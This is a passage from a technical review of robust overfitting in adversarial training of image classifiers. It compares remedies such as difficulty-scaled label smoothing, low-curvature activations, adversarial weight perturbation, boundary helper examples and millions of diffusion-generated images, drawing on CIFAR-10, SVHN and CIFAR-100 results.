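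| None | 87.19% | 51.80% | 85.66% | 54.08% |
| Hardest 10% removed | 86.44% | 52.56% | 84.07% | 54.64% |
| Uniform smoothing | 86.96% | 51.99% | 86.32% | 54.02% |
| Smoothing scaled to difficulty | 87.13% | 54.03% | 85.36% | 55.19% |

Uniform smoothing had almost no effect, while scaled smoothing, which concentrates the same amount of smoothing on hard images, added 2.2 points to PGD-AT with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Lee and colleagues also found that with scaled smoothing the network fitted the hard training images less closely and the easier ones faster, and test accuracy rose as training accuracy fell. This is good evidence that fitting hard images confidently does harm, but the comparison does not show whether the boundary changed.

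At a budget of 2/255, scaled smoothing still raised robust accuracy from 83.04% to 84.51%. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* confirms that robust overfitting is much milder at that budget, so the method must do something besides preventing the late decline in robust accuracy.

On SVHN, scaled smoothing raised the accuracy of PGD-AT from 52.9% to 76.5% under PGD, but only from 35.2% to 42.0% under adaptive auto attack. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from PGD failing to find adversarial examples that still exist. Softer labels may make the loss less useful for finding these examples, which is a reason to evaluate these remedies with stronger attacks.

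### Activation functions with less curvature

Changing the activation function tests the role of geometry more directly. In Singla and colleagues' ResNet-18s, activation functions with less curvature gave lower input curvature and a smaller late decline. The table also includes the functions between the two extremes and each network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The three less familiar functions are smooth alternatives to ReLU, listed in order of decreasing curvature.

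| Activation function | Robust training, final | Robust test, early-stopped | Robust test, final | Clean test, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.27% | 50.31% | 47.21% | 82.53% |
| ReLU | 82.46% | 51.06% | 49.25% | 83.73% |
| GeLU | 65.45% | 50.15% | 49.31% | 82.81% |
| Mish | 57.00% | 49.62% | 49.18% | 80.05% |
| SiLU | 56.15% | 49.41% | 48.91% | 80.55% |

Replacing ReLU with SiLU almost removed the decline in robust accuracy, but mainly by lowering the peak. The final network was no more robust, and its clean accuracy was 3.2 points lower. The change was more useful on CIFAR-100, where final robust accuracy rose from 18.8% to 24.3% and clean accuracy from 51.6% to 52.7%.

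Singla and colleagues also varied curvature within one family of activation functions, *x*·σ(β*x*), whose largest second derivative is β/2. The function is SiLU when β = 1 and approaches ReLU as β grows.

| β | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.00% | 45.24% | 73.57% |
| 1 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 80.55% |
| 2 | 69.65% | 49.60% | 83.39% |
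| 4 | 83.00% | 49.92% | 84.48% |
| 10 | 89.20% | 50.63% | 83.57% |

As the curvature of the function rose twentyfold, the generalisation gap grew from 1.8 to 38.6 points, but final robust test accuracy also rose. The network with β = 10 fitted its training images more closely than the ReLU network, and its final robust test accuracy was 1.4 points higher. A larger gap, and presumably more memorisation, can therefore accompany better final robustness.

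Low-curvature activations also limit what the network can learn in general. At β = 0 the activation function is a straight line, and a network with only such activations can compute little more than a linear function. A low β may therefore prevent memorisation by making the network too inflexible, which would explain the 10-point loss of clean accuracy at β = 0.5. Leaky ReLU, which lets part of a negative signal through, behaved similarly although it has a sharp corner. Letting half of the negative signal through cut the gap from 33 points to 4 and lowered clean accuracy from 83.7% to 79.6%.

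Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed curvature regularisation, which penalises the curvature of the loss directly, as a way to obtain robust networks without training on adversarial examples. According to *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020), such methods train faster than adversarial training but are only about as robust. That comparison does not test whether a flatter loss would prevent the late decline in PGD-AT. Dong and colleagues' finding that loss curvature does not track the robust generalisation gap gives some reason to doubt that it would.

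### Perturbing the weights

Wu, Xia and Wang started from flatness in weight space, the one measure that tracked the gap reliably in Dong and colleagues' comparison. Their method trains the network to keep a low adversarial loss even after a small, harmful change *v* to its weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|\theta_l\|}\; \rho(\theta + v)$$

where ρ is the adversarial loss averaged over the training images and *l* numbers the layers. For each batch, the procedure is as follows:

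1. Attack the images, as in PGD-AT.
2. Move the weights in the direction that raises the loss of the whole batch most, changing each layer by at most a share γ of its size, typically 0.5%.
3. Compute the usual training update at the moved weights.
4. Undo the move and apply the update to the original weights.

The extra step adds about 8% to the training time. It plausibly hinders memorisation, because a fit to one image that depends on precise settings of the weights will not survive the move. With a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and γ = 1%, it raised final robust accuracy from 44.4% to 54.7%. Its effect on the decline was also large in three other settings:

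| Setting | PGD-AT, best | PGD-AT, final | Weight perturbation, best | Weight perturbation, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.36% | 44.49% | 59.12% | 55.87% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.22% | 20.82% | 30.71% | 30.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.15% | 65.93% | 72.69% | 72.08% |

The method also improved the best checkpoints, so early stopping could not have produced the whole gain. On a wide network under AutoAttack, it raised the robust accuracy of PGD-AT from 52.6% to 54.0% and lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point. With TRADES, robust accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.2%, and clean accuracy also rose slightly.

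But flatness alone does not make a network robust. When Wu, Xia and Wang perturbed the weights in random directions instead, the perturbations had to be as large as the weights to flatten the loss as much as adversarial perturbations 0.5% of that size. Such large perturbations made the network hard to train, and its robust test accuracy fell. Early stopping gave the flattest loss of the established methods they compared, but not the highest robust accuracy, because training ended before the network had learned as much.

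Yu, Han and colleagues' version moves the weights only to raise the loss of images that the network already fits well. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, it halved the share of training images with a loss below 0.5, to about 20%. It also prevented most of the decline in robust accuracy, raising final accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.6% to 50.0%, but it lowered clean accuracy from 84.4% to 81.8%.

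### Helper examples near the boundary

Networks might lose clean accuracy because they memorise less. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* tests whether adding helper examples to training can recover the lost accuracy. While PGD perturbs an image, the method keeps the first version that the network misclassifies, which lies just across the decision boundary, and trains on it together with the fully perturbed version. Both versions keep the original label and have a temporal-ensembling penalty. Finding the helper takes only one extra pass through the network.

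| CIFAR-10, final checkpoint | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.37% | 42.64% |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.73% | 48.95% |
| The same with helpers | 84.46% | 48.80% |
| Weight perturbation and temporal ensembling | 80.74% | 50.46% |
| The same with helpers | 83.75% | 50.30% |

The helpers recovered 1.7 to 3.0 points of clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness. On CIFAR-100, they raised the combined method's clean accuracy from 57.4% to 62.5% but lowered its AutoAttack accuracy by 0.8 points. Most of the clean accuracy that these remedies lose on CIFAR-10 therefore does not seem to depend on the memorisation they prevent. Helpers affect where the decision boundary lies near the training images, but the comparison does not show whether they make it simpler.

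Mahdi and colleagues use earlier adversarial examples for a different purpose, to stop the boundary from shifting back and forth between epochs. Their method, MemLoss, stores the perturbed images from the last *K* epochs and adds a term to the TRADES loss for each:

$$\sum_{k=n-K}^{n-1} \beta_k'\; \mathcal{D}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_k')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x_k')\big)$$

where *n* is the current epoch, $x_k'$ is the perturbed image from epoch *k*, $\beta_k'$ is a weight and $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The last factor gives more weight to old perturbations that fool the network again. Mahdi and colleagues report higher clean accuracy than with existing methods while robustness stayed strong. This is awkward for the simplest form of the memorisation hypothesis, because MemLoss pushes the network to fit more points in the ball around each training image. The results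 concern accuracy, however, and not the late decline.

### Millions of generated images

Adding training images has had the largest effect. Early work generated the extra images with diffusion models. According to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), Gowal and colleagues found in 2021 that adding more generated images reduced the robust generalisation gap, and Rebuffi and colleagues prevented robust overfitting with one million generated images.

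Wang, Pang and colleagues measured how the late decline depends on the number of generated images, using a newer diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs. With up to a million generated images, each epoch contained 15,000 original and 35,000 generated images, so the amount of computation stayed the same. The second column is calculated from those numbers.

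| Generated images | Average uses of each | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.37% | 45.29% | 82.59% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 85.47% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 87.47% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 89.48% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76% | 62.77% | 90.58% |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35% | 63.50% | 90.89% |
| 50 million | Less than 1 | 64.53% | 64.51% | 91.15% |

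With 500,000 images, the late decline in robust accuracy shrank from nine percentage points to nothing measurable, and it did not return with millions more. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained on 20 million images for up to 2,400 epochs, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 67.31% at the best checkpoint and 67.30% at the end. Longer training now helped, as it does in ordinary training.

Memorisation also fell, at least on average, since training accuracy dropped as the number of images grew. But one in five training images in the 2,400-epoch run was still an original photograph, so the network trained on each original about 480 times, more often than in the 400-epoch run without generated images. Repeating the originals is therefore not enough to cause the decline. Measuring robust accuracy on the 50,000 originals alone would show whether the network memorised them without harm or no longer memorised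 them.

It is also unclear what the generated images contribute. The diffusion model was trained only on the same 50,000 photographs, so it could not supply information about CIFAR-10 from outside the training set. It may act as a regulariser by spreading that information over many plausible variations. Image quality mattered a great deal. A million images from a five-step process gave 57.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 63.4% for a million from a 20-step process. For sets of up to a million, Wang, Pang and colleagues also kept only the 20% of images that an ordinary classifier scored highest. This selection may have diluted the hard examples with clear ones, but the decline was also absent with larger, unselected sets.

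*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds that training a classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model improves adversarial training across several datasets and settings. This benefit is in addition to that of extra images.

### The limits of more data

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples, with one original image for every seven generated ones. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that it still ranked first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 on RobustBench, the standard public ranking. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on that ranking, all from 2018 to 2024, so it may lag behind the field.

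A network trained only on generated images reached 93.3% accuracy on clean images and 71.7% under AutoAttack. It cannot have memorised the CIFAR-10 photographs directly, yet its accuracy still fell by more than 21 points under attack. Preventing the late decline evidently removes only part of the difference between clean and robust accuracy.

To estimate how far more data could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images, using almost every image only once. They fitted the test loss with

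$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of images, and *a* and *b* set how quickly each term shrinks. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The full version lets *B* and *E* depend on image quality. Even with perfect images, the fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

Some of the remaining error occurs because the attack makes the labelled object hard to recognise. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 perturbed test images that the best network had misclassified. They could not reliably recognise the labelled object in 727 of them. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. So at 8/255, an attack on a very robust network can change what people see in about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images. This gives some direct support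 to Dong and colleagues' argument about unsuitable labels, although the human sample is tiny and the images come from the test set. In preliminary experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks during training can also produce such images.

Robust overfitting remains a practical problem when training uses less data or computation. Lee and Chung (2026) describe it as a central failure mode of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

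### Why a successful remedy is weak evidence for its rationale

Temporal ensembling was based on the view that images with a high loss cause robust overfitting, and Yu, Han and colleagues' weight perturbation on the view that images with a low loss do. Both methods remove most of the decline on CIFAR-10. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead attributes robust overfitting to the objective of adversarial training itself. Its alternative has the attacker maximise the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one, rather than the training loss. This also eliminated robust overfitting, so the three proposed causes cannot each be the only one.

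The first two remedies also make the network fit its training images less closely. We would therefore expect them to work under any explanation in which the decline accompanies close fitting, whether the harm comes from unsuitable labels, fragile patterns or sharp directions in weight space.

A successful remedy is even weaker evidence about the boundary. In the linear example given earlier, the signal adds 0.1 to the correct score under attack, and memorised noise that raises each training score by 1 lowers robust test accuracy to 59%. Suppose that softer labels end the memorisation once it has raised each score by 0.2. The noise then disturbs new scores only a fifth as much, and robust accuracy is

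$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1}{0.2 \times 0.45}\right) \approx 87\%$$

The remedy recovers most of the lost robustness, and the boundary is a flat plane with and without it.

A regulariser may also help because it happens to suit the attack. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues analyse adversarially trained binary classifiers with many input dimensions and find that, when data are scarce, the choice of norm for the penalty matters more as perturbations grow. A well-matched penalty could therefore improve robust accuracy a good deal without addressing why it declines late in training.

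Cases where a remedy fails are more informative. Temporal ensembling failed on SVHN when the network had fitted the training images before the penalty began. SiLU nearly removed the decline in Singla and colleagues' ResNet-18, but did not prevent it in Wang, Pang and colleagues' much wider network, even with label smoothing and weight averaging. Without generated images, that network lost nine points and ended with a robust generalisation gap of nearly 60. The two SiLU studies also differ in loss function and length of training, so the comparison is rough. But in both failures, the decline came after the network had fitted its training set closely despite the remedy.
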